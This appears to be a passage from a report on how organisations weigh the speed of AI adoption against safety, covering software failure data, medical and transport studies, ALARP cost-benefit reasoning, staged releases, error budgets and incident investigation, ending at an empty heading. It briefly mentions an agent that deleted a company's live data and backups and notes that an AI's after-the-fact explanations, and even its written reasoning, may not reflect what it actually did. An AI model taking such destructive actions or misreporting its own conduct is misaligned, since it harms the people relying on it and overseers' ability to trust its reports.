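Two company accounts are consistent with this. Gene Kim's foreword to the DORA report describes a trial at Adidas in which teams that could work independently and got fast feedback became 20% to 30% more productive. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central planning software gained little or nothing. *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices*, by Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, says the company's engineers increased their output 2.5 times without lowering their standards, and credits the healthy state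 they started from. Both examples are mainly about productivity, though, and successful companies are more likely to write about their experience.

DORA also calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because nearly 40% of its respondents were in groups that did well at both. This shows that some teams can be fast and stable at once, but not what happens when an ordinary team suddenly speeds up.

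The amplifier explanation can't be tested if people decide which organisations were "strong" by looking at how well they did with AI, because it will then fit any result. In a fair test, researchers would rate each organisation's practices before it adopts AI and then measure which ones become less stable. The explanation would fail, at least for safety, if the strong organisations lost as much stability as the weak ones.

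Faros reports almost exactly that. It found no evidence that strong engineering performance before AI protected organisations from the decline in quality. It still calls the practices that DORA recommends "necessary but not sufficient". Its finding doesn't support "necessary", because it doesn't show that the practices make a measurable difference. DORA could reply that a team can perform well without having the right practices. A team might have had few failures only because it released very little, and then struggled when AI increased the volume.

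The more volatile failure rates in DX's data fit the amplifier explanation but don't test it. Rates could also have spread out because some companies adopted AI faster or let their changes grow larger, regardless of how good they were beforehand. Amplification plausibly explains which companies gain productivity from AI, but it hasn't yet been shown to explain which ones stay safe, so even a company with excellent engineers should measure its failures.

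### Incident counts outside software

No other industry has comparable measurements from thousands of organisations. Instead, people often cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Recorded incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. In the *Newsweek* opinion article *Who's in control of your business?*, Vincze (2026) quotes the Index as evidence of urgency.

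These are counts of reports, so they can't show whether AI is becoming riskier to use. If AI use doubled over the same year, a 55% rise in incidents would mean fewer incidents per use. Reports may also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI failures. But near misses in factories rarely reach a newspaper, so the database must leave out many events. The total also includes many harms unrelated to operational safety, such as fake images. The database is still useful for finding examples of what can go wrong.

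### Measured effects in hospitals, transport and industry

The best single study comes from medicine. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with the help of an AI or by two radiologists in the usual way. The AI sorted the images by risk so that most needed only one radiologist, which cut the number of readings by 44%. To measure safety, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and may have been missed at the earlier one. In results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that an increase of 20% or more with the AI is unlikely.

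MASAI measured both speed and undetected harm in the same randomly assigned groups, which none of the large software datasets do. It tested one product on one narrow task in a country with a well-organised screening programme, so its result is weak evidence about a hospital that gives its staff a general-purpose chatbot.

A 2025 study at 15 clinics in Nairobi is closer to that situation. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI tested an AI that warned clinicians about possible mistakes during nearly 40,000 patient visits. Independent doctors who examined a sample of the records found that clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI made the underlying model and helped write the study, so an independent repeat would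 be valuable.

In transport, the clearest figures come from driverless taxis. Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found about 80% fewer crashes involving an injury. Even that distance is too short to compare deaths, since American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles. These cars also have no driver, so the result doesn't show whether a person supervising an AI, as in Tempe, is safer than one driving alone. For AI that advises air traffic controllers, pilots or railway maintenance crews, there seem to be no published accident figures from before and after adoption.

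Evidence from warehouse robots applies only partly to AI. Brad Greenwood and colleagues studied injury records from Amazon's American warehouses and found that those with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. Robots may spare workers heavy lifting and long walks but make them repeat the same movements faster. Whether a company considers this result a success may depend on whether it counts only severe injuries or all injuries equally.

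Nobody seems to have measured whether using AI to write safety procedures raises or lowers the number of injuries in factories. A single factory would need years of injury data to find out, but it could compare the procedures themselves within weeks. It could pick 50 procedures written by people and 50 drafted by an AI and reviewed by a person, all for machines of similar complexity. A technician who doesn't know which are which would then try each one on its machine, with the machine safely isolated by other means, and count the missing steps.

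## Weighing speed against risk and setting the pace

To set its pace, an organisation needs to know how often things fail and decide how much failure it will accept for the extra speed. The usual method is to put a price on the failures and the speed and compare them, which works fairly well for ordinary software faults but badly for rare disasters and injuries.

### DORA's sample calculation

DORA works through such a comparison in Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), using an invented company with 500 technical staff and a product that earns $100 million a year. The inputs are illustrative, and DORA calls the result a "high-uncertainty estimate" meant to start a conversation.

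Before it adopts AI, the company makes 50 releases a year, of which 5% fail. Each failure takes four hours to repair, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000. The yearly cost of downtime is therefore:

50 × 5% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000

With AI, DORA assumes 56 releases and a failure rate of 6%, and leaves the other figures alone:

56 × 6% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

The increase is $344,000. Six more releases at the old failure rate would cost $120,000, and the extra percentage point across all 56 releases adds the other $224,000. (Counting the change in failure rate first would attribute $200,000 to the higher rate and $144,000 to the extra releases, because $24,000 of the cost arises only when both rise.) Even if AI made no release riskier, releasing more often would cost the company about $120,000 more a year.

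DORA sets this cost against everything else that changes in the first year.

| Item | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|
| Staff time saved | +$11,000,000 |
| Revenue from six more features | +$990,000 |
| Extra downtime | −$344,000 |
| Tools, training and infrastructure | −$5,065,000 |
| Work lost while staff learn | −$3,300,000 |
| Net benefit | +$3,281,000 |

On these figures, downtime hardly matters. Each additional percentage point in the failure rate costs $224,000, so the rate would have to reach about 20.6% to cancel out the benefit. If it rose as steeply as incidents per change did in Faros's data, it would reach about 17%, and the company would still come out slightly ahead.

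The result depends far more on the assumed $11 million in saved staff time. DORA assumes that AI saves each person 12.5% of their time, or one hour in an eight-hour day, and values that time at the cost of hiring more people to do the same work. The company saves cash only if it would otherwise have hired those people. DORA also cites estimates of 40 to 150 minutes saved a day. At 40 minutes, the company would lose about $386,000 in the first year.

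DORA suggests also running a conservative scenario, for example by multiplying the value by 0.8 and the costs by 1.5. The company then loses about $3.2 million. But DORA counts downtime as a negative part of the value, so the 0.8 multiplier also shrinks the downtime loss, from $344,000 to about $275,000. An analysis of safety risk should therefore vary the failure rate and the recovery time separately.

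The company would also struggle to tell whether its failure rate had risen from 5% to 6%. It would need about 8,000 releases at each rate to detect a difference that small reliably, which would take more than a century at 56 releases a year.

InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* reports that DORA recommends responding to the extra downtime with automated tests and smaller releases rather than by delaying adoption. This advice is reasonable for a company whose worst failure lasts four hours.

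### What the average hides

Suppose AI also adds a small chance of something much worse, such as an agent destroying customers' records and every backup. If that would cost the company $100 million, an extra 3.3% chance of it each year has an expected annual cost of $3.3 million, which cancels the net benefit.

A 3.3% yearly chance means one such disaster about every 30 years on average. The company would have a 72% chance of getting through its first ten years without one. If it did, its accounts would show a gain from AI throughout that decade, and anyone who had argued for more caution would appear to have been wrong.

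The 3.3% threshold applies to the first year, when the company also pays for the learning period. If the other figures stayed the same, the yearly benefit would later rise to about $6.6 million, and it would take a 6.6% chance of disaster to cancel it. The expected cost is the same for a certain loss of $3.3 million and a 3.3% chance of losing $100 million, but a company that would go bankrupt after losing $100 million should consider the gamble worse, especially if its insurance excludes AI.

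### How little a clean record proves

A company that has never had such a disaster can't conclude from that alone that its chance of one is tiny. In 1983, the statistician James Hanley gave a simple way to estimate how high the chance could be, now known as the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level.

If each trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. The rule's upper limit on p is the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time, so (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, the solution is close to 3/n.

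*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to doctors, particularly surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because none of their own patients has come to harm. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 10%.

For the invented company, each year is one trial. It would need about 91 years without a disaster to rule out a yearly chance of disaster above 3.3%. After three years without one, it can't even rule out a 60% chance.

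Pooling records from 91 similar companies could supply the same evidence in one year. But the rule requires independent trials, and companies that use the same AI model or cloud host may all be exposed to the same flaw. If they are, their 91 clean records would be much weaker evidence. Older records are also weaker evidence if the model changes every few months, because they come from trials of a different system.

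But the upper limit is a poor estimate of the actual risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as one to be conservative can lead to bad decisions later. A company with 20 clean years that took 3/20, or 15%, as its yearly chance of a disaster would expect to lose $15 million a year and would reject almost any new technology. They recommend combining the record with other evidence. If comparable companies had two such disasters in 200 company-years, the company could add its own 20 clean years and estimate the chance at 2/220, or about 0.9%.

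Where no comparable records exist, engineers can estimate the chance of a disaster by breaking it into steps that happen more often. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous deletion about once a year, permission limits fail to stop one attempt in ten, and restoring from backup fails one time in twenty. The yearly chance of permanent loss is then about 0.5%. The company can test each figure in months. But it can multiply them only if the failures are independent, and they would not have been at PocketOS, because its backups shared a volume with its live database.

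### Why an injury is different

If speed and risk are compared in money, enough saved hours could outweigh a lost arm. Such a comparison is tolerable in DORA's example because the company receives the gains and pays for most of the downtime. In the lockout factory, the company would keep the savings from faster drafting, but the worker would lose the arm, which no payment could restore.

The British duty to do everything reasonably practicable tilts the comparison towards safety. Safety specialists usually call this test ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains it in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are in "gross disproportion" to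 the risk it would reduce.

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it may have to spend more than the benefit is worth. According to HSE, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

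The lockout factory falls between those extremes. Suppose having a technician try an AI-drafted procedure on the machine costs £60 and cuts the chance that the procedure will permanently disable someone from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values preventing such an injury at £207,200 in 2003 prices, so the expected benefit is about £37. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the factory would skip the trial because it costs more than the expected benefit. To skip it under ALARP, the factory would have to show that a cost of 1.6 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and it would probably fail.

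HSE sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, but the acceptable ratio rises with the risk. HSE considers a ratio above ten unlikely even for a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. In its worked example, such an explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Preventing it over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, so the owner might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

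That sum is small for so many lives because the explosion is so unlikely. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be £9.3 million. Engineers can sometimes support a figure like 1 in 100,000 by studying how valves and pipes fail, but nobody has comparable data for a new AI model. HSE expects companies to test how much changing the inputs changes the answer. It also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to skip established good practice, unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

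Speed counts in the test because HSE lets a company include production that it permanently loses when a safety measure slows the work. If production is only deferred, the company can generally count the cost of the delay but not the full value of the output. So if a factory waits two weeks for a technician but can make the same goods later, it can't treat everything the machine would have made as lost.

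HSE applies the same duty to any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. Its guidelines for inspectors date from 2001 and are under review, although HSE says it doesn't intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

The gross-disproportion rule has critics. SHP, a British magazine for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, decided 25 years before the Health and Safety at Work Act created the criminal duty that HSE enforces. This raises a fair question about the rule's legal origin, but it doesn't show that a simple comparison of costs and benefits would protect workers better.

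### The economists' reply

Economists reply that everyone puts a price on life in practice. A company that installs a £50,000 guard but rejects a £5 million one has set a limit on what it will pay for safety, whether or not it writes the limit down. In 2003, HSE itself valued preventing a death at £1,336,800.

That figure is less callous than it sounds, because it reflects what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would accept in exchange for their life. If 100,000 people would each pay about £13 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay about £1.3 million to prevent one death on average.

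Explicit values can also save lives. If one department spends £10 million for each death it prevents while another turns down measures that would cost £200,000 for each, moving money from the first to the second would prevent more deaths. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of such values for this reason, and predicts that they will increase spending on some risks and reduce it on others.

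The economists are right that someone who refuses to state a value still chooses one. Their argument is most persuasive for a government, which spends the public's money on the public's safety. It is weaker for the lockout factory, because the factory would be weighing its own savings against the risk to a worker's arm, and the worker never chose between the faster procedure and the safer one. The factory can use money values to decide which safety measures to buy first, but it has good reason to give extra weight to injuries when deciding how fast to work.

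### When waiting does the harm

The case for speed is strong when delay leaves people exposed to an existing danger. In October 2026, two critical flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, AI had found them before attackers did. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October.

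Organisations had to decide whether to install the patches at once. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, describes the older habit of letting a patch "bake in", or waiting for other people to discover whether it breaks anything. Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, thinks waiting is now too risky.

Suppose a new patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage that costs $200,000, and waiting a week would reduce that chance to 1%. Waiting saves $8,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $2 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.4%. Waiting was often a reasonable choice when attackers took months to exploit a new flaw, but it is a poor one now that they take days.

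An organisation can't always tell beforehand which situation it is in. Jones (2026) notes in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that earlier threat warnings had been slow to come true, which had brought scrutiny on the security community. But the US cybersecurity agency and outside researchers had confirmed successful attacks through the PHP flaws by 27 October, within a week of the emergency.

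Fast patching then caused damage of its own. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to patch PHP in October, and in mid-November PHP patches crashed an internal network that its staff use for classified messages. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the disruption lasted three days, although sources said it hadn't harmed intelligence operations.

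The NSA's outage was one of several that month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration that stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Only the NSA's outage has a known connection to flaws found by AI, so the month's outages are weak evidence that AI is making systems less reliable in general. They more strongly support the view that routine repairs can break important systems, which matters more as AI finds more flaws to repair.

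Delaying an AI that is good at spotting physical dangers can also lead to injuries. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* covers HSE's review of about 250 industrial cases of AI, including systems that inspect equipment or watch for failures. Suppose a company with 40 cranes expects such a system to catch two dangerous brake faults a year that its inspectors would miss. Six more months of testing would, on average, leave one of those faults in a working crane. If the AI in the Nairobi clinics prevents about one diagnostic error in six, each month of delay exposes patients at other clinics to errors it could have prevented.

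The crane company can get most of this benefit early by adding the AI while keeping all its existing inspections. A false alarm then wastes an hour's work, and a missed fault leaves the crane no more dangerous than before, as long as the inspectors stay as careful. The company would need much more evidence that the AI is reliable before cancelling any inspections. An organisation can therefore often move quickly when it uses AI to add a safeguard, but it should be slower to let AI replace an existing one.

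### Releasing in stages

An organisation can limit the harm from both haste and delay by giving an AI more to do in stages. It starts with a trial in which the AI does the work but nobody uses the results. It then releases the AI on a small scale, so that a mistake can reach only a few people or machines, and later more widely. Before starting, the organisation writes down the conditions for moving to the next stage, how it will undo a bad result and what will make it stop.

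For the lockout factory, the plan might look like this.

| Stage | What the AI does | Condition for starting | What happens after a missed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without effect | Drafts procedures for 60 machines that already have tested ones | It has each machine's manual and current air diagram | The technician records the error, and nobody uses the draft |
| Small release | Drafts procedures for three simple machines a week, and a technician tries each | The factory has corrected the cause of every hazard missed in the trial, and a repeat trial found none | The factory withdraws the procedure and keeps the machine shut down until a person writes a new one |
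| Wider release | Drafts up to ten procedures a week, and a technician still tries each | Thirty procedures have passed their trials on the machine without a missed hazard | The factory also stops new drafts and rechecks every procedure from the same version of the AI |

The rule of three shows why the technician's check stays in the final stage. After sixty drafts without an error, a factory could rule out only error rates above 5%. Even with 200 machines and a perfect record, it couldn't rule out a rate of 1.5%, at which three of its procedures would lack a step that could save someone's arm. A factory that size will never produce enough procedures to show from its own records that the check is unnecessary.

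A shop whose agent handles 3,000 small refunds a week can gather evidence much faster. If a full check of one week's refunds finds no errors, the shop can rule out error rates above 0.1%, and a single error would raise that limit to only about 0.16%. The shop can therefore expand the agent's work within weeks. The safe pace depends on both how bad a mistake would be and how quickly evidence accumulates, and the most dangerous tasks are often too rare to provide much evidence.

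These figures apply only if the trial resembles the real work. Sixty drafts for nearly identical presses might provide little more evidence than one draft. A trial in which the drafts aren't used also can't show how people will behave once they rely on the AI, so the factory should measure again how often its reviewers catch errors during the small release.

Stages work for urgent patches too, though they have to be much shorter. A company with 200 web servers could patch five of them, watch for an hour and then patch the rest. That would catch many faulty patches and add an hour of exposure instead of a week. In the meantime, the company could take its most sensitive sites offline.

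It is worth rehearsing a rollback, which means returning to the last arrangement that worked, before anyone needs it. A software team can often restore the previous version in minutes, but it can't unsend a payment or an email. At the lockout factory, rolling back a procedure includes finding every printed copy taped to a machine. If nobody can undo an action, a small release is safer only because it affects fewer people, so safety depends more on limiting the AI's permissions.

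A gradual release does not catch every fault. Microsoft traced part of its November outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun deploying over the summer. The defect caused trouble only months later, during a server upgrade. An organisation should therefore keep the ability to roll back for longer than the release takes, and retest old changes when the systems around them change.

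### Error budgets and the power to stop

An error budget is the amount of failure that an organisation agrees in advance to accept. Engineers at Google popularised the idea for online services. If a service aims to be available 99.9% of the time, its budget is 0.1% of the month, or about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. While some of the budget remains, the team may release changes as fast as it likes. Once the team has used up the budget, new changes stop until reliability recovers.

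A budget for failures prevents many arguments about speed. Developers who want to release more have a reason to make each release safer, because failures use up the budget they need. Managers can also see when a team is being too cautious, because a team that never uses any of its budget could probably move faster.

DORA's invented company had ten hours of downtime a year before AI. Suppose it adopts that as its yearly budget. With AI, it would average 13.4 hours a year, so it would use up the budget in about nine months. It would then have to pause new features and spend the time on better tests or faster recovery. If it cut its average recovery time from four hours to just under three, it could keep all 56 releases and a 6% failure rate without exceeding the budget.

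The period a budget covers matters as much as its size. If the company split its ten hours evenly across four quarters, each would have a budget of 2.5 hours, and one ordinary four-hour failure would exceed it. A rolling total for the past twelve months would be fairer. Urgent security patches should continue even when the budget has run out, since stopping them could cause more harm than it prevents.

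Nobody should set an error budget for lost arms, because that would treat some injuries as acceptable. The factory can set one for lesser failures that give early warning, such as drafts the technician has to send back. If more than one in ten drafts fail their trial on the machine, the factory could stop new drafts and find out why. One missed hazard in a procedure that workers are already using should be enough to stop.

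The organisation should name a person to apply these rules, with the power to stop the AI, and a deputy for nights and holidays. That person must be able to act without asking permission, because a stop that needs several approvals will come too late. Restarting the AI should be harder than stopping it. For example, anyone on the shop floor might be allowed to stop it, while only the named person could restart it, after writing down what had changed.

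The named person also needs to practice stopping the AI. In a drill, they could switch it off on a normal working day to see whether the work continues. If the factory can no longer write a procedure without the AI, nobody will dare to stop it when production is behind schedule.

### How targets and competition defeat the rules

Such rules are easy to evade. A team that has spent its error budget can label its next feature an urgent repair, or record a serious failure as a minor one. A manager who has promised customers a launch date can shorten the small release from six weeks to one. The people making these choices needn't be dishonest, because each choice may look sensible at the time.

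Goldstein blames incentives. In Goldstein's view, company boards have spent the past 18 months mainly asking their technology teams how much AI they were using, and many technology chiefs' performance reviews probably now include AI adoption. Teams told to move fast did so, possibly without anyone checking whether the code was secure. The opinion article offers no data on performance reviews, but it cites a 2026 KPMG survey in which 62% of US technology leaders said pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security.

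Prevented accidents are also harder to measure than delayed launches. Goldstein tells executives, "You will not get a slide for the outage you avoided." The article proposes spending as much on stability and security as on AI, and judging technology leaders at least as much on whether systems stay up as on how much AI they adopt. Equal spending is an arbitrary target, since some companies need much more security work than others, but the change to performance reviews is sensible and cheap.

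A company can also make its rules harder to evade. It can set the conditions for each stage before it announces a launch date, and have someone outside the project decide how serious each failure was. A senior executive who wants to skip a stage should sign the exception and explain it to the board, and any downtime that follows should still count against the error budget. The person who can stop the AI should not have a bonus that depends on the launch.

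Competition is harder for one company to deal with alone. Suppose two rival warehouse firms are each considering a three-month trial before deploying new robots. If only one skips the trial, it can cut its prices first and take customers from the other. If both skip it, neither gains an advantage, and workers at both firms share the floor with untested machines. Each firm might prefer that both run the trial, but neither wants to be the only one that does.

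A law that binds both firms removes much of this pressure if the regulator enforces it. ALARP helps because a British employer can't excuse a missing safeguard by pointing to a rival that saves money without it. But HSE doesn't treat a high standard as compulsory merely because a few employers have adopted it, and inspectors should enforce it only once HSE has recognised it as good practice. For a new technology such as AI, the first firms to run careful trials may therefore bear the cost alone for some time. Large customers can shorten that period by requiring the same trial from every supplier bidding for their work.

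## Investigating a failure and assigning responsibility

Trials and limits make failures rarer but don't eliminate them, so an organisation should decide in advance how it will investigate them. People often settle on an explanation within hours of an accident, and the records that could show it is wrong may disappear within weeks.

### Contain the harm and save the evidence

The review can wait until nobody else is in danger. Amazon Web Services' guide *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* tells teams to deal with the harm before they analyse it. In the lockout factory, that means getting the worker to hospital, isolating the machine by another method and collecting every printed copy of the procedure. The factory should also withdraw its other AI-drafted procedures until somebody has checked that they account for stored energy.

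Containment can destroy evidence. If an engineer stops a misbehaving agent by updating its model or wiping its workspace, nobody may be able to work out what it did. It is safer to cut off the agent's access and copy everything before making other changes.

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), investigators need a full record of the AI's inputs and outputs, including the standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the AI retrieved. They also need the exact version of the model and of the software around it, its settings, and a record of what each tool did.

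Vendors may not keep these records for long. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that approved customers could arrange for no storage. The lockout injury came two months after the supervisor's approval, so under a 30-day policy the vendor would already have deleted the safety manager's request. The factory should therefore save the request, the unedited draft and the model version with every procedure it approves.

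Investigators who have the exact version of the AI can run the same request a hundred times. If 90 of the drafts omit the trapped air, a short test before the first use would have exposed the fault. If only two omit it, a test of twenty drafts would have missed the fault about two times in three. The AI's explanation afterwards is weak evidence, as it was at PocketOS. The reasoning that some models write out before they act is more useful because it predates the failure, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how the model reached its output.

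### Rebuild what the operator saw

AWS tells its teams to start the timeline at the problem's trigger, which may come well before anybody noticed the problem, and to explain any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes. With an AI output, the trigger may have happened months earlier. In the factory, it might be the day engineering stopped updating the air diagram.

The timeline should show what was on the operator's screen, which warnings appeared and how much other work was waiting. Investigators already know that someone lost the use of an arm, so the missing step looks obvious to them. The supervisor had forty drafts to review, and this one read fluently, with no sign that a step was missing.

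It makes sense only then to ask what that person knew, could do and had time for, since fair blame depends on all three. Records can supply much of this information. Training files show whether the supervisor had learned any pneumatics, the approval log shows how long each document took, and records of earlier refusals show whether managers respected them. Someone other than the manager who set the workload should interview the supervisor soon, before the official account changes what the supervisor remembers.

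### Compensation, repair and culpability

An investigation has to answer three questions separately: who compensates the injured person, what must change, and whether anyone is culpable. These questions require different evidence and can be answered at different times. Workers' compensation can pay for the arm injury without a finding of fault, so the worker should not have to wait for the other two answers. Deciding what to change requires an honest account of everything that contributed, including factors that were nobody's fault. Culpability concerns one person's conduct, and that person should be able to see the evidence and respond.

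An investigation into what went wrong is less effective when an organisation mixes it with deciding who is to blame. A supervisor who suspects that an interview could lead to dismissal will say as little as possible. A company worried about a lawsuit may avoid writing down a fault that it needs to repair. Different people should therefore run the safety review and any disciplinary process. The company still can't promise to keep the review completely secret, because a court may order it to hand the review over.

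To find what must change, AWS uses the "five whys", in which the team asks why the problem happened, then why that cause arose, and so on. If an answer is "human error", the team has to ask why the error was possible. In the factory, the procedure lacked a step because the AI never received the machine's manual, because the request form didn't ask for one. That chain leaves out the review, so a second chain traces the supervisor's approval back to the missing training and the forty documents. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* adds a useful question about why existing tests did not catch the problem.

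### Slips, risky choices and recklessness

Aviation and medicine use a method called just culture to judge individuals. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting in civil aviation describes it as a culture that doesn't punish front-line staff for conduct in keeping with their experience and training, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. In health care, the engineer and lawyer David Marx popularised dividing unsafe conduct into three types.

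| Conduct | Example in the lockout factory | Fair response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The supervisor means to reject a draft but clicks "approve" | Support the supervisor and redesign the screen |
| Risky choice | The supervisor skims the draft because the last fifty were fine | Coach the supervisor and remove whatever rewarded skimming |
| Recklessness | The supervisor notices that the air step is missing and approves the draft anyway to finish early | Discipline |

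A person who makes a risky choice doesn't recognise the danger or wrongly thinks the choice is justified, whereas a reckless person knows the danger is serious and ignores it. A supervisor who read the whole draft carefully but had never learned about trapped air should be grouped with people who made slips, because the remedy is training.

To help judge an individual's culpability, investigators can apply the substitution test by asking whether a competent peer with the same training would have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual achieves little, because the next person in the job would probably repeat the error. The psychologist James Reason popularised the test in 1997 and credited it to Neil Johnston. Britain's National Health Service included it in a 2018 guide, which also tells managers to consider whether the person intended harm, was unwell or knowingly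 departed from a workable procedure.

The factory could actually run the test by giving the same draft to five similar supervisors, mixed in with the other thirty-nine documents and with the same deadline, without mentioning the injury. If four of them approve it, a different supervisor would probably not have saved the worker's arm. Asking the five what they would have done is much less reliable, since people who know about an accident tend to overestimate how easily they would have prevented it.

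If every supervisor signs documents unread, they will all pass the test. It can show that one person was no worse than the others, but not that the practice is acceptable. In that case, investigators should apply the test one level up and ask whether a competent plant manager would have assigned forty documents to somebody with no training in pneumatics.

### The objection from deterrence

Critics object that people take more care when they fear punishment, and that just culture removes that fear. The injured worker might also feel that a supervisor who receives only coaching has been treated too leniently.

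Punishment can't deter slips, because nobody decides to make one. It might deter some risky choices, but it also deters people from admitting them. In 2001 Denmark changed its law to protect air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year after the change. The increase suggests that controllers had left most of their mistakes unreported under the old law, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

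The objection is stronger when a company treats deliberate misconduct as an honest error. O'Reilly's *Embracing the Human Elements* states that human error "should never be a 'cause'", but also that an organisation must not tolerate gross negligence. The rule about causes is too strong if taken literally, since a slip can help to cause an accident, but it is a good reason to keep investigating after finding one.

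Deterrence probably works best on people who have time to weigh their choices, such as a manager who sets a workload or an executive who skips a trial. Just culture still lets an organisation discipline them for recklessness, and it doesn't protect the company from fines or claims.

### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in the first week of March 2026. The worst, on 5 March, lasted about six hours and left many shoppers unable to check out or see prices. Amazon blamed a software deployment.

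NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports figures that *Business Insider* took from internal documents. On 2 March, wrong delivery times at Amazon's checkout led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and the company's AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible. On 5 March, somebody changed the live site without going through the formal documentation and approval process, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage that followed.

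On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology staff discussed the outages at their weekly meeting. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* had seen an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper had seen two versions of a document for the meeting, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI from the later one.

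Amazon published a reply the next day. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon called the cause a "user error" unrelated to AI, and said its own systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

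The accounts of the approval rule are partly compatible. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes reports of stricter reviews for about 335 critical systems. NDTV says engineers working on them needed two people to review each change. If those rules applied to every change, whether a person or AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully say it had no new rule about AI. But the newspaper and Amazon contradict each other on senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Treadwell might have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, though neither side has said so.

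If NDTV's figures are right, the outage linked to Q accounted for about 2% of the orders lost on the two days. Skipping an ordinary approval process did far more damage but received much less attention.

### User error, AI error or system error

The public evidence isn't enough to show how the engineer, the AI tool and Amazon's systems each contributed to the one incident involving AI.

| Fact | Why it matters | What is public |
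|---|---|---|
| What the wiki page said | The tool may have repeated a wrong page accurately or drawn a wrong conclusion from it | Only that the page was outdated |
| What the tool showed the engineer | A link to the page and its date would have given the engineer a reason to doubt the advice | Nothing |
| What the engineer knew, and how much time they had | The substitution test depends on both | Nothing |
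| Which checks the change went through | A second reviewer or an automatic test might have caught it | Nothing about this incident |
| Why the error spread | It would identify the missing safeguard | Amazon says only that its systems allowed it |

Amazon could justify the label "user error" only by showing that a competent engineer would have rejected the advice. "AI error" would fit if the tool misread the page or omitted its age. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* calls the episode a "wiki hallucination", which would be inaccurate if the tool correctly repeated an old page. Amazon could fix an outdated page by maintaining the wiki, but it would need to change the tool or check its claims if the tool had invented the advice.

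"System error" has the best support so far, because Amazon was responsible for the outdated page and says its systems let one mistake spread too widely. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the *Business Insider* report, says that some of the recent failures involved two-person approvals that were missing or that staff had bypassed, but not whether this incident was one of them. All three labels can be correct at once.

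### The Kiro dispute

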